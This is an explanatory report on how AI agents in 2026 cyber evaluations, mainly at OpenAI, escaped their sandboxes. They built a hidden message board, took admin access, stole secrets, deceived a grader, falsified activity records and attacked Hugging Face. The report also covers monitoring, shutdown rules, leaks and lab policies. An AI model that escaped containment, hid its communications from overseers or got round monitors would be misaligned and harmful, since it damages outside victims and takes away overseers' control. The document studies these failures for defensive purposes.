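OpenAI has two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of machines. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox should still face the second layer. OpenAI has also added controls meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. These changes address specific failures from July, but they will make an attack much harder only if the layers do not depend on the same software or credentials.

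OpenAI restricted internet access further in October. The August plan had still allowed some research workloads to fetch live pages, case by case. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the company's most advanced models now train with a stored version of the web. This lets models practise research without a live connection, but the system that serves the stored pages is another shared service to protect.

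One of AISI's changes addresses the faulty prompts that had made its task look impossible. In August the institute said it was adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The checks are part of a review of test design that it now considers complete. A known solution should give an agent less reason to try other routes, but the agent may still fail to find it. No solution is known in advance when the test is whether a model can find flaws that no human has found.

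OpenAI's most informative change was to attack its own barriers with its strongest models. Their findings included ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The same kinds of failure led to the attack on Hugging Face. The stronger barriers still needed testing, and a lab that relies on design alone is unlikely to know where its range is weak.

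Using an AI agent to test a range's containment carries a smaller version of the risk the range is meant to contain, because an agent that succeeds has broken through the barrier. NIST, NSA and CISA advise labs to test their controls with both humans and AI before using them, and to assume that agents will frequently find mistakes in them. They advise using AI testers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring labs to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. OpenAI is still working on the framework and describes a full safety case as an aspiration.

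## Who watches the agent, and who can stop it?

Barriers sometimes fail, so a lab also needs people who notice when an agent gets past one and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the agents either carried on or were soon running again.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board in Artifactory, the shared package service, and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whether the team could have stopped a training run. The leaders who handled the next emergency, in July, did not know about the board, so any warning from the team had not reached them in a usable form.

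On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about network scanning inside the research environment. On-call responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. Even so, they advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a network scan may not have seemed unusual. More seriously, the responders also missed that agents had taken administrator access to Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July.

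It is unclear who had the final say on continuing the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff "determined" that it could continue, but according to OpenAI's own account, they only advised that it could. If they only advised, either someone else made the decision or nobody did.

By 5 July, Artifactory had crashed and the right people were involved. Responders found accounts and software that did not belong there. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

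The leaders in charge could have kept the evaluations off for longer, but the problem looked to them like a software flaw. They did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier. The evaluations could restart once the hole the agents had used was closed, without anyone having to explain why the agents had used it. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

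OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

OpenAI now accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The hindsight caveat is fair for May, when one team had seen one agent misbehave. It is much less convincing for 5 July. Responders had found an administrator-level break-in by then, but the same kind of test restarted two days later.

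OpenAI also says that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which helps explain why several groups of staff each knew part of what had happened. But the company had handled another problem better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built for long tasks. When the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, OpenAI paused access to it. The company built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. In that case, staff had recognised that the model's behaviour was the problem, so they needed evidence about that behaviour before restoring access.

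### How long did each incident go unnoticed?

For each incident, the table starts from the first known action against an outsider. Detection means when the organisation running the test noticed, even if a victim noticed sooner.

| | First action against an outsider | Detection | Containment | Time to detection | From detection to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 9 July | 19 July | 20 July, when ExploitGym was fully blocked | 10 days | About a day; responders began stopping runs after 5½ hours |
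| **Anthropic, first three incidents** | April | 23 July | 23 July, when the company stopped all cyber evaluations | About 3 months | Same day |
| **AISI** | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July, when staff ended every run | About 3 days | Within an hour |

OpenAI's delay would be longer if the table included earlier misconduct. From 13 May, agents in separate training work had been using Hugging Face credentials whose owners had accidentally exposed them online. If that was the first harmful act, 67 days passed before the alert on 19 July. OpenAI has no evidence that the use of these credentials was connected to the July break-in.

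In Anthropic's case, containment meant stopping the evaluations in July, which could only prevent new runs. Nobody stopped any of the Claude attacks while they were happening, and those runs ended by themselves. The fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for at least six months.

AISI did best, partly because its agent used Tor, which security tools often watch for. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have continued longer.

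The alerts at OpenAI and AISI came from security monitoring of networks, accounts and services. This monitoring can detect unusual activity, but a hacking test produces a lot of it. The responders on 27 June had to decide whether they were seeing the exercise or an agent that had left it.

### What chain-of-thought monitoring reads

Chain-of-thought monitoring can make that decision easier because it also looks at why the agent is acting. OpenAI quotes an agent that described itself as attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and called this "arguably unauthorized", whereas a network log would show only the connection.

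OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's expanded monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators review any available reasoning, the agent's tool use and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

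OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in the system as of October: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Human responders come after them. This order saves computing power because the detectors that need the least of it check everything, while the more demanding ones check only what looks suspicious. In August, monitoring still took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI.

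OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors before the incident, but it did not use them on these evaluations. It had focused its monitoring on many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it says it considered the riskiest work because it could combine advanced models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. An evaluation in a sandbox with no direct internet connection presumably looked safer. As a result, agents with their usual safeguards removed attempted hacks without any monitoring of their reasoning.

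OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. There was enough time for that warning, since the agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, about three days later. The agents also reasoned very openly, even when they were planning to deceive the automatic grader.

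But this estimate was made with hindsight. OpenAI tested monitoring that it had expanded after the incident, and during its investigation it had made the monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. They may do much worse on new kinds of behaviour.

Paging the security team also helps only if somebody acts on the page. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, much more notice than estimated, but the run continued. Better monitoring would probably have helped responders understand what was happening, but they would still have needed a rule requiring them to stop the run.

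Monitoring a model's reasoning could also become less reliable. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. OpenAI says it wants to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide. Monitors can also accept an agent's mistakes, as some of Anthropic's did with Mythos 5.

### What would happen in a million runs?

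Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs it first reviewed. At the same rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43:

6 ÷ 141,006 × 1,000,000 ≈ 42.6

The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of a break-in and that the runs are independent. Neither assumption fits Anthropic's data perfectly. Four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company in the same scenario. Counting separate incidents instead of runs gives 3 in 141,006, or about 21 per million.

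Six break-ins is also a small number to extrapolate from. Even if every run were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 16 to 93 break-ins per million runs. The rate also depends heavily on the test, as the contrast with AISI's figures showed.

A self-improvement loop breaks both assumptions more seriously. It is meant to change how the agent behaves, so the break-in rate is unlikely to stay constant, and some kinds of misconduct became more common during OpenAI's training. If an agent started at Anthropic's rate and that rate doubled after every 100,000 runs, a million runs would produce about 4,350 break-ins instead of 43. The doubling is hypothetical, and a loop that penalised the agent for leaving its scope could lower the rate instead.

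The runs in a loop are also connected, because each attempt starts with what earlier ones learned. If one agent finds a way out, it can store the method for the others to use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. At Anthropic's rate, 30,000 independent runs would produce one or two break-ins, but about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face because the message board connected them. A supervisor who had planned for one or two isolated failures would have been badly unprepared.

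If a monitor catches all 43 break-ins in a million runs but wrongly flags one harmless run in every 1,000, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 4% of its alerts will be real. Staff who answer that many false alarms may start to assume that the next alert is false too. This is a good reason to have several layers of automated review before anyone is paged.

### New rules for stopping a run

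On 27 June, the run continued because nobody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI has reversed that default for its most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. It aims to page its safety, security and research teams, at any hour, within 30 minutes after its monitors detect the activity. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

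This rule should prevent a repeat of June, but it may be too slow to prevent the first theft. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. Three minutes later it had secrets from one of the company's servers, and by 05:04 stolen credentials were on the message board. If the upload had triggered an alert at the 30-minute limit, the alert would have arrived at 05:05. A pause within the following half hour would still have prevented most of the damage, because the agents kept going until 13 July.

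OpenAI would need to catch the agents' earlier misconduct to prevent the theft altogether. It also wants to rely less on people. In August it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and its long-term goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. That would save time but remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

#### Tools that stop many runs at once

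A decision to stop is of little use if staff can't find everything that needs stopping. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

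In August OpenAI said it was developing tools to halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. At that speed, most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

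Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This is sensible after agents obtained credentials for a security tool in July, because an agent that disabled Control Room would also shut itself down. The drawback is that an ordinary fault could interrupt a lot of legitimate research.

#### Who may start it again?

OpenAI has also made restarting harder than it was on 7 July. Immediately after it discovered the incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one, and each had to meet conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not get automatic clearance.

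Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. In late August, OpenAI was still delaying its largest planned training run until smaller runs gave more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models were aligned.

OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its August report does not name the roles that would hold that authority. If the people who run an experiment can also decide that it is safe to resume, they have a reason to accept a weak explanation, because every pause delays their results.

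Pausing a model may disrupt a company's work less than it seems. OpenAI restricted its upcoming Astra model on 7 August after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Other models received 17.2% more, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Managers may be more willing to stop a dangerous model if they can immediately use its chips for other work. But stopping that model then does little to slow the lab as a whole, and the other models also need monitoring.

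OpenAI has expanded that monitoring. In August, it began requiring monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement also covered every other use with tools. In October, OpenAI reported that it monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It would now monitor an evaluation like the one in July, at least if the evaluation used one of those models.

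### Can outsiders check?

OpenAI mostly reviews its own safeguards. A group of its safety leaders assesses them and makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings about the July incident, but it did so as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

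METR and Redwood Research have been the main outside reviewers. Besides investigating the Hugging Face attack, they tested whether OpenAI's monitoring could be trusted. One employee from each organisation worked on this from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several previously unknown weaknesses in the system.

They had unusually deep access. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They needed this access to answer their two main questions: how much of the agents' activity the monitors covered, and whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitors. An outsider with access only to OpenAI's public products could not have answered either question.

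That dependence on access also limits outside review. OpenAI decides whom to admit and what they may see, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation. Rein and Kaufman delivered their full findings to OpenAI's researchers and security staff in a 61-page internal report. There is good reason to keep such a report private, because an attacker or a future model could learn from it how to avoid the monitors. But without it, outsiders can't fully judge how serious the gaps were or whether OpenAI has closed them.

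A reviewer who relies on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it for fear of not being invited back. The published work shows little sign of this so far. METR and Redwood contradicted part of OpenAI's first account of the attack and listed the limits the company had set. Still, their independence would be easier to rely on if OpenAI could not withdraw their access at will.

The other two organisations have turned to METR as well. In July Anthropic was discussing a review that would include access to all the transcripts and some access to the models involved. AISI said in August that it wanted METR to review its incident, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope. METR could therefore compare all three cases, which no single lab could do. If its methods miss something, though, all three reviews may miss it.

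Outside review has also been slower than the agents. Rein and Kaufman examined the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July and did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was already making. Their findings were a good reason to improve the old system, but they are not evidence that the new one works.

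## How can learned attacks leak?

Even if a lab stops an agent in time, what the agent has learned can outlast the run. It may be stored in a strategy library, in the weights of a trained attacker, or in files and credentials that agents leave on shared systems.

| Where the knowledge sits | Who could obtain it | How easily they could reuse it | Does deletion work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy library** | Staff, intruders, and any agent that can read the files | Very easily, often with a different model | Only if every copy goes and no model has trained on the contents |
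| **Attacker's weights** | Anyone who copies the weights; anyone who can send the model requests can use its skills | With suitable computers and a harness, they could produce new attacks | Only if the lab also finds every saved version and every model derived from it |
| **Leftover files and credentials** | Anyone who can reach the shared system, which may be the whole internet | Immediately, while the credentials still work | Partly; someone must also cancel the credentials |

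### A library that nobody planned

Researchers usually build a strategy library on purpose and know where it is. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in Artifactory in July 2026 was an exception. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files on the main board. The agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to store it there.

On the first evening, many agents posted questions and requests. Later they mostly shared information and ideas, especially about ways to cheat. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

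Other agents quickly used this material. A few developed the technique for falsifying activity records, then packaged and posted it on the board for others to use. When one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in.

Knowledge also passed from one model to another through the board. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, but OpenAI found that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent had taken a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten rows of a protected dataset.

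Any agent with the basic permissions for installing software packages could read or write on the board. A lab that restricts its official attack library may therefore still have a second one that almost any agent can open.

### Why didn't clearing the board work?

OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the earlier message board. Agents running on the research model then built a new one using a different feature of the service. That model had trained while the old board existed, so it may have learned the general idea of leaving messages for other agents.

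OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that rewards had reinforced the habit. It thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious in July. But agents had created the first board in May without an earlier one to copy. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents in July could see traces of one another's package downloads, which may have been enough to suggest the idea. Clearing a store may therefore not stop agents from building another, though it's unclear from this case how much the model's training contributed to the new board.

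Deleting the main board would also have left some of the material in place. Agents had set up another board about five hours earlier, and some exchanged files through an outside service or Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through Artifactory, but this excludes exchanges elsewhere.

A lab also has a good reason not to delete everything, because investigators need records. OpenAI preserved the compromised service's storage when it took the service offline on 5 July, and it later gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of the messages from the new board. However, each copy of such records is another attack library to protect.

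### What stays in the weights?

A lab can delete a single entry from a strategy library. A model's weights don't store each attack in a separate place, so to remove one, the lab generally has to retrain the model or withdraw it.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began replacing the encryption keys. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could no longer run the model.

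OpenAI contained the model but kept its weights. New keys protect the stored copies from anyone who has an old key, but they don't protect a copy that someone has already taken and decrypted. A lab can also overlook a copy, as OpenAI had when it found another version still running on 29 July.

Attack skills can spread without anyone copying the weights. Labs sometimes use distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, so an internal attacker could pass on some of its behaviour to a public product. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the research model contributed to released models in this way. OpenAI plans to test the alignment of internal models that other models learn from, and to improve its filters for model-written training data that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour.

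For this reason, it makes sense for OpenAI to keep GPT-Red separate from its products, but this does not protect against an insider or intruder who gains access to GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues do not describe how OpenAI stores GPT-Red's weights or who may run the model.

### Files and credentials left behind

The agents that regained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July found the leftover keys and code in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

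The agents ran on an unreleased model from the same family as OpenAI's upcoming Astra, but with different later training. This model had not taken part in the original attack, so an agent can recognise the value of an attack tool it did not help make. The episode also shows that deleting accounts is not enough, because agents could keep making new credentials as long as Artifactory accepted the stolen signing key. OpenAI had to invalidate the key to stop them.

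From 9 to 13 July, agents kept attack code and stolen credentials outside OpenAI's systems, in another person's account on a storage service. OpenAI later preserved the publicly accessible files as evidence and removed them. Agents also posted secrets from Hugging Face publicly, and other agents later downloaded and decrypted them.

The agents had found the password for that storage account in a public archive of pasted text. Archives can keep a copy after the owner deletes the original, so the only reliable remedy is to cancel the exposed password.

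Agents in AISI's test passed on access more directly. iTnews reports that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents on the same test could use them. AISI found that later agents used accounts and other material that an earlier one had left.

The login details were public, so a human attacker could have used them too. During the clean-up, AISI and GitHub also notified the users the agents had contacted.

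### What happened when human-made attack tools leaked?

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release and auction hacking tools from the Equation Group, a team that researchers believe works for the US National Security Agency (NSA). CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, lists leaked tools for attacking Cisco routers, Windows computers and Linux mail servers. It is still unclear how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. They may have come from a hacked NSA server, or an employee may have left them exposed on a remote computer after using them.

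The group released its most damaging batch on 14 April 2017. The security company Rapid7 (2017) reported that the batch contained no zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. But four of the attacks used flaws that had been patched only the month before, and many computers still lacked the patches.

The leaked tools soon caused harm. One of them, DoublePulsar, had infected more than 200,000 machines by 25 April, according to figures cited by the security firm mnemonic (2017). On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using EternalBlue, a leaked attack on one of the recently patched flaws. Fortune (2017) reported fears that criminals could now use the agency's powerful cyber weapons.

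Another destructive program, NotPetya, followed on 27 June. According to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019), WannaCry and NotPetya each caused billions of dollars in damage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the losses from the accused officers' malware at nearly $1 billion for three victims alone.

Outsiders had some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's *Buckeye* found that the Buckeye hacking group had used Equation Group tools at least a year before the leak. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for the European Union's institutions, said nobody knew how the group had obtained them.

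Buckeye may have copied one of the Equation Group's tools by capturing network traffic during an attack. Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* describes this as the main assumption. It also reports strong evidence that another Chinese group had the actual files for a different Equation Group attack. If the assumption about Buckeye is right, using an attack on a real target can be enough to leak it. An AI lab takes the same risk when its agents reach real systems, since the victims may keep detailed logs.

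#### How FireEye responded to a theft

In December 2020 the security company FireEye (2020) announced that state-sponsored hackers had stolen its red team's tools. The tools ranged from simple scripts for gathering information about a target to complete attack frameworks. Many were already public, and none contained a zero-day exploit or used an unknown technique.

FireEye did not know whether the thieves would use the tools or publish them, so when it announced the theft, it also released hundreds of countermeasures that defenders could use without having the tools. These included rules that common security programs could use to recognise the tools, and a list of flaws that organisations needed to fix. FireEye also shared the countermeasures with government agencies and other security companies.

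FireEye had seen no one use the stolen tools. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) also reported no known malicious use, but warned that attackers could use the tools to take control of systems. These statements came too early to show how much harm the countermeasures prevented. The tools were also less dangerous because they relied on known methods. Still, the countermeasures made the tools easier to detect and put little burden on defenders.

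The NSA, by contrast, had not commented on any of the Shadow Brokers' leaks when Fortune reported on WannaCry. Its silence probably made the tools harder to defend against. They also did more damage because the Shadow Brokers had released them publicly and some worked against software used all over the world.

FireEye could respond quickly because it knew what it had lost. An AI lab may not know what its agents have learned, especially if they keep a library that nobody planned. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI models to sort through the messages on OpenAI's board. OpenAI did take a similar protective step with the flaws in Artifactory by helping JFrog, the software's maker, check the patches.

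### Do attacks lose their value once defenders train on them?

A leak might matter less if the lab can train its next model to resist the stolen attacks. GPT-Red provides good evidence that this can work. According to Wallace and colleagues, an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection attacks that nearly always worked against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 learned to resist most of them.

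Other researchers independently discovered the same class of attack around the same time, so a thief who stole it from OpenAI would have gained only a brief advantage. Keeping an attack secret is less useful when other people can find it themselves.

Training protects only the models that receive it. Wallace and colleagues saved attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on other versions of GPT. The attacks worked much more often on earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. A customer who kept using an older model would remain exposed to these attacks after the newest model had improved.

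A leak's usefulness against another company's model depends partly on what leaked. Finished attacks often fail against a different defender, as many of GPT-Red's did, but the general principles that Xiong and colleagues carried over from Claude to Gemini still helped. An explanation of why an attack works may therefore stay useful longer than the attack itself.

Stolen attacker weights could stay useful even longer, because the thief could use the model to write a new attack for each target. But GPT-Red would be much less of a threat to models that had trained against it, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, on which only 0.05% of its direct injections worked.

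Training an AI model to resist attacks does not stop attacks on ordinary software. Someone has to fix the software, and its users have to install the patch. WannaCry spread about two months after a patch was available for the flaw it exploited, so an attack can remain useful for months after defenders know how to stop it.

Attackers can also update an old tool. CCDCOE describes how people modified a leaked attack on Cisco equipment to work on newer versions of the software. AI agents may make this faster. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents adapted a published Linux attack to the machine they were using so they could get out of their container.

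### Which protections do labs use?

OpenAI and AISI have described several ways to keep attack knowledge from spreading. Some were in use before the July incidents, but most came afterwards.

| Protection | What labs report doing | What is only planned or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate attacker models** | OpenAI keeps GPT-Red apart from deployed models | OpenAI plans to test internal models that help train others |
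| **Secure weights** | OpenAI encrypted the research model, moved it to restricted storage and began replacing its keys | OpenAI had not reported finishing the key replacement in August |
| **Limited access** | OpenAI closed the research model to its own researchers; AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models during its response | Australian government guidance recommends short-lived credentials |
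| **Separation between runs** | OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research environment and put high-risk code in virtual machines | OpenAI planned to isolate, restrict or replace other shared services |
| **Clean-up** | OpenAI removed public files and began rebuilding the affected systems; AISI removed its agents' material from GitHub | NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible |

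Restricting which people can use a model may not stop its agents from sharing what they have learned. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model before the incident, but its agents could still leave tools and credentials for agents running on other models.

Single-use infrastructure has a limit of its own, because a fresh machine does not remove what a model has already learned in training.

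A lab also needs to keep some attacks for its own defensive work. OpenAI saved GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and test whether the model had improved. A thief could use this collection without obtaining GPT-Red's weights, but Wallace and colleagues do not explain how OpenAI protects it.

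## What do lab policies and laws require for internal use?

Labs adopted most of the protections described so far voluntarily. Governments have begun to regulate the most capable models, mainly by requiring each company to publish a safety policy and follow it. A lab therefore writes most of the rules it must follow before running an attacker agent internally.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of hacking ability. A model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

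OpenAI requires strong security controls for a High model. It also requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, even if it never plans to release the model.

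The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

It is unclear how these rules applied to the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The framework covers significant agents that the company uses only internally, but it does not define "large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could argue that tens of thousands of agents taking a test did not count. The framework also firmly instructs testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, which removes one protection, but it is much vaguer about what should replace that protection. It lists sandboxes, restricted internet access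 and monitoring only as examples of possible safeguards against a misaligned model.

OpenAI had already warned in the same document that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. But the framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold.

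### How do Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework. Its main tools are a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic put four versions into effect between February and May 2026. The February version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

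The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". For AI research, it distinguishes acceleration, where AI has already sped up progress, from automation, where AI could replace a whole research team.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (2026, except where noted) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber threshold** | High and Critical, as described above | No formal threshold in version 2.2, which applied until February 2026 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
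| **AI research threshold** | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | AI-accelerated progress, either observed or expected | AI has substantially sped up AI progress, or could fully automate any Google team working on AI |
| **Internal use** | Covered for significant new agents; Critical rules apply during development | Risk reports discuss how much AI speeds up the company's own research | Large-scale internal use covered for the AI research levels |
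| **Who decides** | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2.2 | Google's governance bodies |
| **What must follow** | Safeguards at High; a halt at Critical until standards exist | A published account of risks and safeguards, with provision for outside review | Security matched to the level, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use for AI research |

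On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Five days earlier METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The assessment is a good example of outside review correcting a company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

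A doubling would fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level. One test for that level is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. At twice that speed, it would take ten. The two companies measure progress differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that two labs in the same position could reach opposite conclusions about whether they had crossed a threshold.

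### Where does a self-improving attacker fit?

No threshold in the table describes an attacker agent that improves itself. OpenAI assesses hacking and self-improvement separately, and it uses "self-improvement" to mean speeding up AI research.

An agent like GPT-Red could become much stronger without reaching either threshold. It specializes in tricking AI models, whereas the cyber levels mainly concern intrusions and software flaws. Training makes it a better attacker but doesn't obviously make it better at AI research. A hacking agent that learns from its attempts would fit the cyber category more easily, but its classification under the policy would depend on how well it attacks, not how fast it is improving.

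OpenAI reviews a model when an update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and it can schedule a review during development if it foresees severe risk. It also treats the result of any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do, because better tools may get more out of it. These rules are sensible, but they don't limit how many rounds of self-improvement an agent may go through before it must be tested again. An agent that stores its lessons in a strategy library may never receive a model update that would prompt a review.

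The framework does connect some risks. If a model is High or Critical in any main category, its safeguards must also withstand whatever ability it has shown to undermine them. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra measures for a model fine-tuned from one below High, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. An attack loop is meant to produce such a gain, so a careful reading of this exception would bring it under review.

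### Why did the labs pause?

OpenAI paused some of its work because of the Hugging Face attack and because of the hacking ability of Astra, which took no part in that attack.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

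On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical capability level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, making Astra its first model at that level. OpenAI reports that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

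It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule, which calls for a halt to development until the company has specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI stopped part of the work on Astra and let the rest continue. It could argue that its new controls were the required safeguards, but outsiders cannot check this because the 2025 framework does not specify what a Critical standard contains. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later the company judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

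Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw the July attack, led by the research model, as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached Critical. They have a case, because the agents found unknown flaws, combined them and broke into a well-defended company, and no human chose the target or the method. That closely resembles the part of the definition about new attacks from a general goal. However, hundreds of agents had pooled their work, so the attack may overstate what one agent could do. Still, if a lab runs a model as many agents at once, a rule about danger should probably count what those agents can do together.

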